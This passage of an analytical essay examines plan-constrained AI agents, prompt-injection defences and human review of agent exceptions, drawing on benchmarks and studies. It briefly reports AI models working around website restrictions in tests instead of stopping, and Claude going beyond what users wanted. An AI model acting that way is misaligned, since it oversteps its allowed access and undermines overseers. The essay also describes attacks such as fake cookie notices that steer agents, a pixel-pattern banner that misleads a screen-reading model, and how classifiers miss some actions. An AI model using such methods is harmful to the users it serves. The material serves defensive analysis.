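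Such checks leave the agent free to deal with exceptions, but the model that judges its actions can be wrong. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because attackers will search for the other 1%. When a plan covers 99% of situations, most of the rest arise by accident rather than from attacks, and they interrupt work more often than they lose the company money.

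*Trident* lets untrusted content influence the plan, but only up to a measured limit. It uses three language models: a planner that chooses the actions without reading untrusted text, a second model that reads that text and answers the planner's questions, and a third that writes the policies for the task before the email is opened. Ordinary software checks everything the models produce and counts each answer toward that limit, as log₂ k bits for a choice among k possibilities.

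With the caterer's email, the planner first wants to know whether there is an invoice, which costs 1 bit. It also has to identify the sender among three approved vendors, which costs log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The total is 2.58 bits, equivalent to six possible combinations of answers. The amount and a draft reply stay hidden from the planner. A second budget covers what the planner can learn from whether an action succeeded or failed. If the two budgets are β and σ, an attacker can select among at most

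2^(β + σ)

courses of action, assuming that the user's inputs and the random choices of the models stay the same. With both budgets at zero, the content can't change the course of action at all, as with a fixed sequence.

This bound grows quickly, with twenty yes-or-no answers allowing more than a million courses of action, and it doesn't measure how harmful any of them would be. *Trident* therefore also relies on a company-wide policy. In the example, the policy permits payments of up to $5,000, and only to accounts in the company's vendor records. An attacker could still get the agent to pay the wrong approved vendor, or to pay too much, up to the limit, but couldn't get it to send money to an account outside those records.

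The agent can then handle some exceptions that nobody planned for. If the caterer also asks for a small damage fee, the second payment exceeds what the task's policy allows but stays within the company's limit, so the software shows the exact payment to the user for approval. Someone at the company still has to keep the vendor records up to date, because the agent can't pay a caterer who isn't in them, even if the user would approve the payment.

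## Experiments with agents that plan before they look

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues tested their claim that interface workflows are "structurally predictable". They mean a planner can write a fallback for each situation an agent might face at a given step, even though the number of possible screens is unlimited. Their experiment partly supports the claim, but the percentages in the paper's abstract are easy to misread.

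### Plans for tools and plans for screens

How much a planner has to foresee depends heavily on its tools. CaMeL-NOVA's plans for OSWorld have about ten times as many branches as plans for AgentDojo (39.7 against 3.7) and make more tool calls (41.1 on average against 4.9). OSWorld's 369 tasks use programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. Browser tasks needed 52 branches on average, and tasks in LibreOffice's word processor needed 23.

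The agent solved far more tasks when its plans had the extra branches. Foerster and colleagues compared two kinds of plan on the same 60 tasks, with a small open model called UI-TARS reading the screen. Plans written without the researchers' instructions on checking and branching had 11.3 branches on average, and with them the agent solved 11 of the 60 tasks (18.3%) at least once in three attempts. When the plans were written with those instructions, it solved 35 (58.3%). The simpler plans mostly succeeded at short jobs, such as changing a font size or installing a browser extension. On longer tasks they had no way to recover from an early error, so later steps failed too.

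This is weaker evidence that a planner can foresee what happens in unfamiliar software, because Foerster and colleagues developed the instructions by studying which plans succeeded on OSWorld. The planner had help from people who knew many of the screens. An office could prepare its planners the same way, but only for programs whose common unexpected behavior its staff had already seen.

### The tasks behind the percentages

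According to the abstract, CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That is a percentage of the 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved without any protection, in one attempt per task, not of all of OSWorld. Foerster and colleagues tested the protected agent only on those 109 tasks, according to an appendix. It solved 62 of them (57%) at least once in five attempts, and 31 (28.4%) with one attempt.

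They chose the task sets for two smaller models in the same way. The table shows how results for plans with checks and branches depend on the task set and the number of attempts.

| Model reading the screen | Tasks | One attempt | Best of three | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | 60 that UI-TARS had solved alone | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same 60 | 38.3% | 55.0% | 68.3% |
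| OpenCUA | 76 that OpenCUA had solved alone | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 that Claude had solved alone | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| UI-TARS | All 339 that a program could score | 15.0% | 22.7% | not tested |

Choosing tasks this way leaves out every task that the protected agent could solve and the unprotected one couldn't. There were at least 17 of these, because UI-TARS solved 60 tasks alone and 77 in three attempts with the plans. The choice also gives the unprotected agent a score of 100% by definition, although that agent would fail some of the same tasks on a second try.

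In a separate experiment, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran UI-TARS three times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded in 25.3% of runs but solved only 15.2% of tasks all three times. These figures imply that if UI-TARS has solved a task once, it has a 60 to 80% chance of solving it again. A fairer comparison on the 60 tasks is therefore 41.7% for the protected agent against perhaps 60 to 80% for the unprotected one.

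The set of 109 also contains few long tasks. Foerster and colleagues stopped the unprotected agents after 15 steps to save time and money. Claude scored 37.7% under that limit, compared with a published score of 58.1% with a 50-step limit. The experiment doesn't show how fixed plans would do on tasks Claude needed more than 15 steps to finish, which probably have more points where a plan can go wrong.

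The abstract's other figure, an improvement of up to 19% for small open models, is a relative gain from 24.4% to 29.0% of the whole benchmark. Both scores include 30 tasks that, according to Foerster and colleagues, a program can't score and OSWorld counts as successes by default. UI-TARS alone solved 60 of the other tasks, which gives (60 + 30)/369, or 24.4%. But it had one attempt at each task, while the protected agent had three. With one attempt, the protected agent solved 51, which gives (51 + 30)/369, or 22.0%, slightly worse than UI-TARS alone.

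If UI-TARS had also had three attempts, the gain would probably have disappeared. In the runs by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, UI-TARS averaged 25.3%. Tasks it solved in all three runs contributed 15.2 percentage points, and tasks it solved once or twice contributed the other 10.1. If it solved every task in the second group twice, that group would make up 10.1 × 3/2, or about 15%, of all tasks. If it solved some of them only once, the group would be larger. UI-TARS must therefore have solved at least 30% of tasks in one or more of its three runs, compared with 29.0% for the protected agent. This is only a rough check, because the two teams' settings may have differed. The protected agent also had the advantage of a much larger model writing its plans.

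Tasks that involve several applications are the most like office work, and the protected agent solved only 11 of 100 such tasks in three attempts. Fixed plans may not be the main reason for this low score, because UI-TARS on its own solved three of these tasks and Claude solved seven, with one attempt each and within the 15-step limit.

Step-by-step agents have improved considerably since these tests. By April 2026, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of its OSWorld runs. Newer models would probably help plan-constrained agents too, mainly by writing better plans. On the 60 tasks, replacing UI-TARS with Claude as the screen reader raised the best-of-five score by about three percentage points. The choice of planner mattered more. In a test of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 and DeepSeek-R1 solved four.

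### What five attempts assume

A best-of-five score counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. In practice, repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the successful one and the failed ones do no harm. OSWorld provides a script that checks the result, but an accounts department has no such script, and five attempts to pay an invoice could result in five payments. An agent can safely repeat a job such as looking up a delivery date, though a person or program still has to decide which answer is right.

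Foerster and colleagues suggest having a selector pick one of several plans, or a program merge them into a larger plan, before anything runs. The planner can write several plans at once because it writes each without knowing how earlier ones fared. But the selector would have to either judge the plans without seeing the screen or read untrusted content itself.

Repeated attempts also helped less than they would if failures were random. If each of the 109 tasks had a 28.4% chance of success per attempt, five attempts would solve 81% of them (1 − 0.716⁵), and twenty would solve nearly all. In fact, five attempts solved 57% and twenty solved almost 73%. The planner evidently fails at some tasks repeatedly, perhaps because it lacks a fact about the software that it needs every time.

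The number of attempts changes which planner scores best. On the 17-task test, GPT-5 solved three tasks at the first attempt, while Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved five. GPT-5 led only after further attempts. Gemini's plans for the same task were very similar, so a second plan rarely succeeded where the first had failed. A company that allows only one attempt might therefore choose a different planner from the one with the highest published score.

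Giving the planner some information as it worked did not consistently improve its results. Foerster and colleagues tested an adaptation of FIDES that chooses one step at a time and can read yes-or-no answers about the screen. On the same 60 tasks, it solved 33.3% in one attempt and 66.7% in five, compared with 41.7% and 65.0% for complete plans. It also cost much more, because the planner had to reread the history at every step. On 17 tasks with five attempts each, model fees were $76.07, compared with $5.40 for complete plans.

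### A computer that nobody else is using

OSWorld tests uncertainty about the starting state fairly well. Each task begins from a prepared state, but the instruction is often a single sentence that doesn't describe that state. The planner has to allow for a browser that may be open or closed, on the right website or the wrong one, which is why so many of the plan's branches come at the start.

However, the benchmarks leave out much of what interrupts office work. No colleague edits the spreadsheet halfway through a task, and no customer phones to change an order. Each task also has a correct result that a script can check, whereas the right way to handle an invoice with no purchase order may be to talk to someone. Foerster and colleagues conclude that academic benchmarks depend less on reacting in real time than researchers had thought. This finding is as much about the benchmarks as about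 computer work. A high score would show that a planner can anticipate screens, but not how often office work requires an unforeseen step.

Even small changes in a screen's appearance can affect agents that look at it before every action. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran tasks three times in an identical environment and three times with cosmetic changes in two of the runs. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved all three times fell from 61.2% with identical runs to 55.7% with the changes. For an agent using GPT-5, it fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be due to chance. The changes didn't affect what the software could do, so a person would hardly call them exceptions. A plan-constrained agent uses a similar model to find buttons, so it would presumably have some of the same trouble.

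### Tasks that change under way

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which every task requires the agent to change its plans. Its 60 tasks involve shopping, managing software projects on GitHub and everyday errands. They take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. During each task, the agent comes across an instruction it needs to follow, such as a notice on a checkout page that it must log in first. Attackers add other instructions that it should ignore.

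Li and colleagues count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring this kind of replanning. *Trident*'s count of 20 data-dependent tasks is higher, probably because some of those need only a simple "if".

The next table gives the range of results across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, except in the last row, which covers a single model.

| Protection | How it works | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
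|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent reads everything and reacts | 10–60% | 12–38% |
| CaMeL | A program fixed beforehand | 0% | 0% |
| Tool Filter | A list of tools fixed beforehand | 2–8% | 0–4% |
| Progent | Tool permissions that change during the task | 3–25% | 0–2% |
| DRIFT | An initial plan, with a validator that can allow departures | 12–37% | 1–6% |
| Meta SecAlign | A model trained to resist injected instructions | 55% | 9% |

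CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the four models. This is the clearest demonstration that a fixed plan can fail completely when the necessary steps become known only during the work. It doesn't show how often that happens in an office, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks of this kind. If 6% of a company's tasks were like these, these failures would affect at most 6% of its work.

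The result also doesn't apply to every fixed plan. Li and colleagues tested the original CaMeL, whose planner had no instructions like those that raised the OSWorld score from 18.3% to 58.3%. A plan could include a branch for login pages, just as CaMeL-NOVA's plans allow for cookie notices. Branches would help less if the web page required something the planner had never encountered.

The instructions given to the agents also make cautious agents look worse. In early tests, agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation when something unexpected came up, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. That makes the scores easier to compare, but in a real office asking could be the right response. A plan-constrained agent that handed all 60 tasks to a person would be useless as automation but much safer than one that guessed.

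The attack success rates are probably too low, because Li and colleagues used a well-known attack that they describe as relatively weak against the latest models. The security of DRIFT and Meta SecAlign is therefore hard to judge. Both complete more tasks than CaMeL because they let the agent respond to some of what it reads, and a better attacker might exploit that.

### Programs compiled from earlier visits

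Other researchers have had a different reason for making agents write complete programs in advance. Asking a language model what to do after every click is slow and expensive. Their systems explore the software beforehand, which avoids much of the guessing.

*ActionEngine* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that first sends an agent through a website to build a map. The map records each type of page, what a user can do there and where each action leads. All the forums on a discussion site count as one type of page, so the map doesn't grow with the number of posts. When a user requests a task, a model reads the relevant part of the map and writes a program in one go. Ordinary software then fills in the clicks and any missing steps between pages.

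Zhong and colleagues tested this on 655 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of several kinds of website. ActionEngine completed 91.2% of them, compared with 82.7% for Claude Code, a step-by-step agent using the same model. It took 27 seconds per task instead of 87 and cost 5 cents instead of 40. Mapping a site took between 36 minutes and a little over four hours.

Zhong and colleagues corrected the maps by running one practice task for each of the benchmark's task templates and repairing whatever failed. The success rate was 73.1% with the original maps and 91.2% with the repaired ones. Most repairs improved the description of an action, the way the program found a button or the time it waited for a page to load. The practice tasks differed from the test tasks but had the same form, so the 91.2% applies to a familiar kind of work on a familiar site. Those conditions may be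 realistic for an accounts department that has processed the same sorts of invoice for years.

ActionEngine can normally go back to looking at the screen when a program fails, but Zhong and colleagues turned this off for the test, so they couldn't measure how often it would have needed to look. The failures give a rough idea. About 22 of the 655 tasks (3.4%) failed because the right step depended on search results the planner couldn't see. For example, it searched a project for "OPT model", but the relevant entries used the names "OPT-175B" and "Open Pre-trained Transformer". A person would have seen the empty results and tried another term. About 23 more tasks failed because the request was ambiguous. One was to update the stock after five pairs of yoga pants had arrived, which could mean adding five or setting the total to five.

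*Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (Winston, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that turns earlier successful runs into reusable tools, such as one that adds an item to a shopping cart. Each tool has conditions that must hold before it runs and conditions that should hold afterwards. A planner writes several programs, rejects any whose steps don't fit together and picks the one with the shortest estimated running time. On 37 tasks in five web applications, the system was about ten times as fast as a standard step-by-step agent and 28 percentage points more accurate.

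Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from the tools rather than from planning first. When Winston and colleagues gave the same tools to a step-by-step GPT-5.4 agent, it was about as accurate as their system on the 27 tasks compared, though still slower. Knowing the website may therefore matter more than whether the agent plans before or after looking. This is encouraging for plan-constrained agents, whose main handicap is not seeing the screen.

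If a check fails because a page has changed, the system plans again without the broken tool or goes back to ordinary clicking and typing. Winston and colleagues don't say in the main text how often this happened. Three of their five applications came from a benchmark of simulated websites, where redesigns are a problem only if someone introduces them.

A program can also run to the end without completing its task. *PreAct* (2026) describes a system that records a successful run and replays it later. According to *TraceCompiler* (2026), which presents a similar system, PreAct checks at every step that the screen is as expected and otherwise hands the task back to the agent. Even so, five of PreAct's programs had a coverage score of 100%, which presumably means that all their steps ran, and a task score of zero. One of them, for a spreadsheet task involving a formula, failed this way in all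 five repetitions. In an office, such a run would look like straight-through processing until someone checked the spreadsheet.

None of these systems is a defence against prompt injection. Live pages can't add steps to a program written from a map, just as they can't add steps to a plan-constrained agent's plan. But the mapping agent has to read the site, including any text that outsiders have posted there, and the recovery step reads the page that caused the failure. An office that relied on such a map for security would need to review it before using it and after every automatic repair.

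### How much one agent varies on one task

An event log of an agent's work varies because the cases differ and because the agent may handle the same case differently each time. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, isolated the second cause by giving agents identical inputs. Four models answered 200 questions ten times each, using only three tools, which let them search for documents, open them and submit an answer. Over ten runs on the same question, the average number of different action sequences was 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

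These are simple tasks of about five steps, so longer office tasks would probably produce more variation. Some variation is harmless, as when an agent opens two documents in the opposite order, but more variation usually went with more errors. Models were right 82 to 87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, compared with 41 to 65% where they used four or more. Part of this gap is because hard questions cause both variation and mistakes.

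A company could use disagreement between runs to decide when to escalate to a person. Mehta found that, for three of the models, accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87 or 88%. The agents then answered 54 to 62% of the questions, which would leave the rest to a person. The method also misses cases where an agent makes the same mistake every time, which accounted for 5.5 to 10% of questions. It suits questions better than payments, because three runs could pay the same invoice three times.

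Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, applied process mining to this kind of variation. They ran a team of three agents 290 times on the calculation 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5 and treated each run as a case in an event log. The resulting process map showed behaviour nobody had specified. In some runs, the calculator agent used a tool for evaluating parentheses, because the model had added parentheses to a formula that had none. In most runs, the manager agent did calculations itself, although its instructions allowed it only to delegate. Fournier and colleagues recommend giving the manager an explicitly empty list of tools, which replaces an instruction with a constraint.

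Rare behaviour can take many runs to detect. If an agent does something in a share p of its runs, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 290 runs, and a test of ten runs would miss it about 90% of the time.

The sequence of tools an agent calls doesn't capture everything that varies between runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the order of an agent's tool calls from the values it passes to them, and hypothesizes that the order varies much less. If this is right, a log that records only activity names would make agents look more consistent than they are. Two runs could both read an invoice and make one payment, but pay different amounts.

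Planning first doesn't remove the variation, because a planner can write a different plan each time. Foerster and colleagues had planners write three plans for each task. For each pair of plans, they divided the number of possible paths the two shared by the number that appeared in either. The result averaged 0.39 for AgentDojo but only 0.04 for screen tasks, although the plans for screens used a similar mix of tools. A manager who approved one plan would have little idea what the next one would contain, unless the company reused the first.

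Reusing a plan doesn't guarantee consistent results either. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had UI-TARS follow the same high-level plan in three runs, with random sampling switched off. It solved 16.9% of tasks all three times, compared with 15.2% when it worked normally and 20.5% when they switched off sampling without fixing the plan. The plan left many choices open, so this doesn't test a complete program like CaMeL-NOVA's, but it does show that individual steps can still go wrong in many ways when the general approach is fixed.

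Clearer requests helped more. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to make the success criteria explicit, and the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for the GPT-5 agent and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rewrites used the benchmark's scoring scripts, so an ordinary user might not do as well. Still, a planner can safely ask the user what "update the stock" means before it starts, because the answer doesn't come from an untrusted page. Some tasks may seem unpredictable only because the request is vague, and one question could settle what the user wants.

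### Predictable steps as targets

An attacker can foresee the same routine steps as a planner. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this by putting a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. When the plan called for the screen-reading model to find the button for accepting cookies, the model returned the position of the advertisement, and the click took the agent to a page the attacker controlled. The researchers call this branch steering, because false information from the screen directs the agent down a path that its plan already allows.

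The attack works partly because the planner can't see which page the agent is on. A step for handling cookies applies to whatever is on the screen, so an attacker can use one fake notice to send the agent to a second website and another fake notice there to send it further. Adding more checks and fallbacks makes a plan less likely to get stuck, but it also makes the agent read the screen more often, which gives an attacker more chances to mislead the agent.

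Foerster and colleagues tried two defences. The first compared the model's answer with the page's underlying code, and the second also had a separate model examine the screenshot. The first caught six of ten attacks and wrongly stopped four of 17 harmless tasks. The second, tested against a different type of advertisement, caught five of ten attacks and wrongly stopped three of 17 harmless tasks. Most of the wrongly stopped tasks involved genuine cookie notices mistaken for fake ones. A second attack, which used a pattern of pixels in a banner, got past even the stronger defence. It made UI-TARS click a particular drug on a medical website and give a plausible reason for doing so.

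The damage an attacker can do depends on the plan's steps. A plan for looking up a drug has no payment step, so the attacker can waste the agent's time or send it to a dangerous page but can't make it transfer money. Foerster and colleagues argue that stealing money through a payment plan would require at least two consistent deceptions, for instance about the recipient field and the confirm button. But if the plan takes the account number from the invoice, the attacker would only need to falsify that number.

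More specific plans were sometimes safer. Several attacks failed because the plan specified an element of the type "button", which an ordinary image advertisement can't contain. The fake notice didn't match, so the agent didn't click it.

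## Deployed agents and the people who handle their exceptions

Companies tend to give agents tasks they expect the agents to finish, whereas researchers often choose benchmark tasks for their difficulty. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied the agents that companies had deployed by late 2025. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom described a system in production or on trial with real users. Most of these agents did short, structured jobs and then handed the work to a person.

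### Short jobs on fixed routes

In 16 of the 20 interviews, the agent followed a workflow that people had laid out beforehand. For example, one team's agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, but has some freedom in how it completes each stage. Only one team let its agent explore without such limits, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

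These workflows fix only the order of business steps, so they restrict an agent less than a plan-constrained design does. Within a stage, the insurance agent can read a document and then decide what to do next, so a malicious document could still influence it. The teams told Pan and colleagues that they put quality ahead of security and got most of their security from simple restrictions, such as giving an agent read-only access to a system.

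In the survey, 68% of the systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Only 60 people answered this question, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The respondents also came largely from agent-building events, an online course and the researchers' professional networks.

The 68% reflects how far developers trusted their agents in 2025 more than how soon work becomes unpredictable. The interviewed teams said they limited the number of steps on purpose, because the problems were complex, the agent's planning varied and long runs were slow. Research prototypes ran for many more steps. A person may also intervene when nothing unusual has happened. For example, if every payment needs a signature, an agent that handles identical invoices will still stop at each one.

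The 16 fixed workflows are somewhat better evidence that predictable work exists, since the agents were serving real users. But Pan and colleagues deliberately studied agents that had reached production or a trial, which leaves out the tasks where companies tried an agent and gave up. Many teams also first gave their agents to their own employees, because mistakes did less harm there and someone was on hand to correct them. I think the survey mostly shows that companies chose predictable tasks and cut the unpredictable parts out of the rest. To learn how much work is predictable, we would need to know which tasks the companies rejected and how many cases each agent passed to a person because the workflow didn't fit.

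### Why agents stop and people interrupt

Usage records show some of the reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and the agents that customers build on its models. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest stretches grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

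The next table lists the most common reasons why Claude stopped before finishing and why users interrupted it, from samples of 500,000 each.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
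| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A planner could deal with some of these before a run begins by asking what a vague request means and checking that it has the necessary access. Choices between approaches are harder to settle in advance, because the options may become clear only after the agent has looked at the files. The corrections are the most worrying for anyone who wants to leave an agent alone with a fixed plan, because Claude hadn't stopped in those cases and somebody had to be watching to notice that it lacked a fact or had misunderstood.

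Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its stops outnumbered users' interruptions. This suggests that Claude has some awareness of when it needs help, although Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude also did the classifying, and programmers may interrupt for different reasons than an accounts clerk would.

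Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also have been giving Claude harder work, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely.

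Across nearly a million actions by customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Many runs could still include an irreversible action, because a run of 40 actions would contain 0.32 of them on average at that rate.

### Approving almost everything

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

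Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A controlled test is more informative. Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

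An automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The people refused only six of the commands it allowed. Combining the two would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

These testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose own database was at risk. Anthropic was also promoting its product, since it published the results when announcing that the classifier would replace routine approvals by default. Willison (2026) accepts that people get tired of confirming actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, where none of 720 attempted attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. In an earlier test, the classifier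 missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted.

The classifier uses an idea from the plan-constrained designs. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the documents the agent has read or the agent's explanations. Text on a malicious web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. But the classifier can't always check where a value came from. When judging a payment, it would see the account number but not whether the agent had copied it from the supplier records or from hidden white text on the invoice.

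Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may well read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because it uses the wrong software library or leaves out a feature, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

### Editing the plan before it runs

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) comes closer to answering that question with an experiment that included flawed plans. It gave 248 people the same six everyday tasks and an agent that wrote a plan for each task, then carried it out in a simulation. One group could only watch. A second could correct each action as the agent proposed it, a third could edit the plan beforehand, and a fourth could do both. The researchers rated the original plans from 1 to 5, and three of the six had flaws.

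| Task | Original plan | Correct with no review | Actions reviewed | Plan edited | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Return flight | 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

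The overall differences in correct results were not statistically significant, but some tasks show which errors each kind of review can fix. In the currency task, the plan put both trades into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step. People who reviewed the actions had no way to add the second trade, so all of them failed. People who edited the plan could fix this, though few managed to. In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't fix that, but reviewing the actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

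Editing also made good plans worse. The three that started with a perfect score averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 afterwards, and the alarm task's score fell the most. Across all six tasks, editing lowered the average score slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. It also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

Working on the plans didn't make people better at judging when to trust the agent, although He and colleagues had expected it to make them more critical. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones. Trusting the flawed plan for the credit card payment was more reasonable than it sounds, because that plan led to the right result 78% of the time without any help.

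The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is very weak by late-2026 standards. Current models write better plans, so reviewers would have fewer flaws to fix and more chances to spoil a working plan. The participants were also crowd workers using an unfamiliar editor for half an hour. An accounts clerk who knows the supplier might do much better with an invoice plan, especially if someone else turned the clerk's comments into changes.

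### A queue of 180 stops

Suppose an accounts department runs 1,000 invoices a day through a plan-constrained agent. If 82% of the runs finish without interruption, as in the earlier calculation, the staff have 180 stopped cases to handle each day. Suppose also that continuing would do harm in one of every 200 stopped cases, for instance because the invoice is forged. The staff would then receive an average of 0.9 harmful cases a day, or 225 in a year of 250 working days.

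A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of the stops and a reviewer who never looks would approve 100%, so a manager could hardly tell them apart by their approval rates. A reviewer who approves 97% might look strict, with 5.4 refusals a day, but at least 4.5 of those would be harmless cases.

If the reviewer did as well as the testers in Anthropic's study, catching 17% of the harmful cases among the first 50 stops and 5% among the other 130, the expected number caught would be

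0.9 × (50 × 0.17 + 130 × 0.05) / 180 = 0.075 per day.

That is one every 13 working days, or about 19 of the 225 in a year. The rates come from programmers looking at commands, and forged invoices may be easier or harder to recognise. Even so, sending a case to a person provides little protection if the person is likely to approve it.

Careful review would take a lot of time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent to write short programs, some of which contained errors that the supplied checks didn't detect. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the error, and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. At 10.8 minutes each, reviewing 180 stops a day would take 32 hours, or four full-time reviewers. At 5.8 minutes, it would take 17 hours, or just over two reviewers. If a clerk needs ten minutes to process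 an invoice by hand, 1,000 invoices take 167 hours, so the agent would save most of the labour even with careful reviewers, though it would be tempting to cut the review time too.

Improving the plan would help more than hurrying the reviewers. If better branches reduced the stops from 18% of runs to 5%, 50 cases a day would remain, and one person could give each nearly ten minutes. The branches would mostly remove harmless cases, such as ordinary freight charges, so harmful ones would make up a larger share of the rest. If there were still 0.9 harmful cases a day, they would be about one in 56.

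The reviewers still wouldn't see the runs that finished. In the original example, 820 invoices a day finish without stopping. If more than about one in 900 of these does harm, the finished runs contain more harmful cases than the queue does. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed deal with this by having a model score the agent's answers, sending the doubtful ones to experts and also checking a random sample of the others. A random sample can show how often a common error occurs, but it is likely to miss a rare one. A reviewer who checked 5% of the finished invoices, 41 a day, would find a one-in-900 problem about once every 22 working days.

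Exceptions also reach the queue only if the agent stops. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had worked around restrictions on outside websites during tests instead of stopping, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). With a plan-constrained agent, ordinary software ends the run when no branch fits, provided the plan's author has made stopping the default. Stopping then doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

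### When stops become rare

If the plan became so good that only one run in 1,000 stopped, the reviewer would get a single case a day. If one in 200 of those cases were harmful, the reviewer would see a harmful one less than once in nine months. The reviewer would have plenty of time for each case but almost no experience with harmful ones.

Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". As Dissanayake and colleagues summarise it, automating routine work turns people into supervisors but takes away the experience they need when the automation fails. Later research found that people monitor reliable automation less closely, and that high levels of automation can leave them unable to understand what the system is doing or to intervene effectively. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) cites Bainbridge and a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris as background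 to its work on supervising agents.

The same problem arises in office work. Strong and Miller worried about where the electronics manufacturer's future experts would come from, and managers at the Dutch home-care agency forgot about approvals.

The coding experiment tested how long a failure keeps people alert. Each participant had six tasks. The agent's program was correct in two, had an error that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent error that the checks didn't detect in the other two. Although the instructions explained that passing the checks didn't guarantee a correct program, participants resolved only 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

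People resolved 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group included only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the result holds up, a single success may undo much of the caution that a failure produces. In an accounts department where one stop in 200 is harmful, the reviewer would nearly always have just seen a run of harmless stops.

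Programming skill mattered as well as alertness. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is a problem for a company that hires inexperienced people to watch its agents, or that expects its experts to keep their skills without doing the work themselves.

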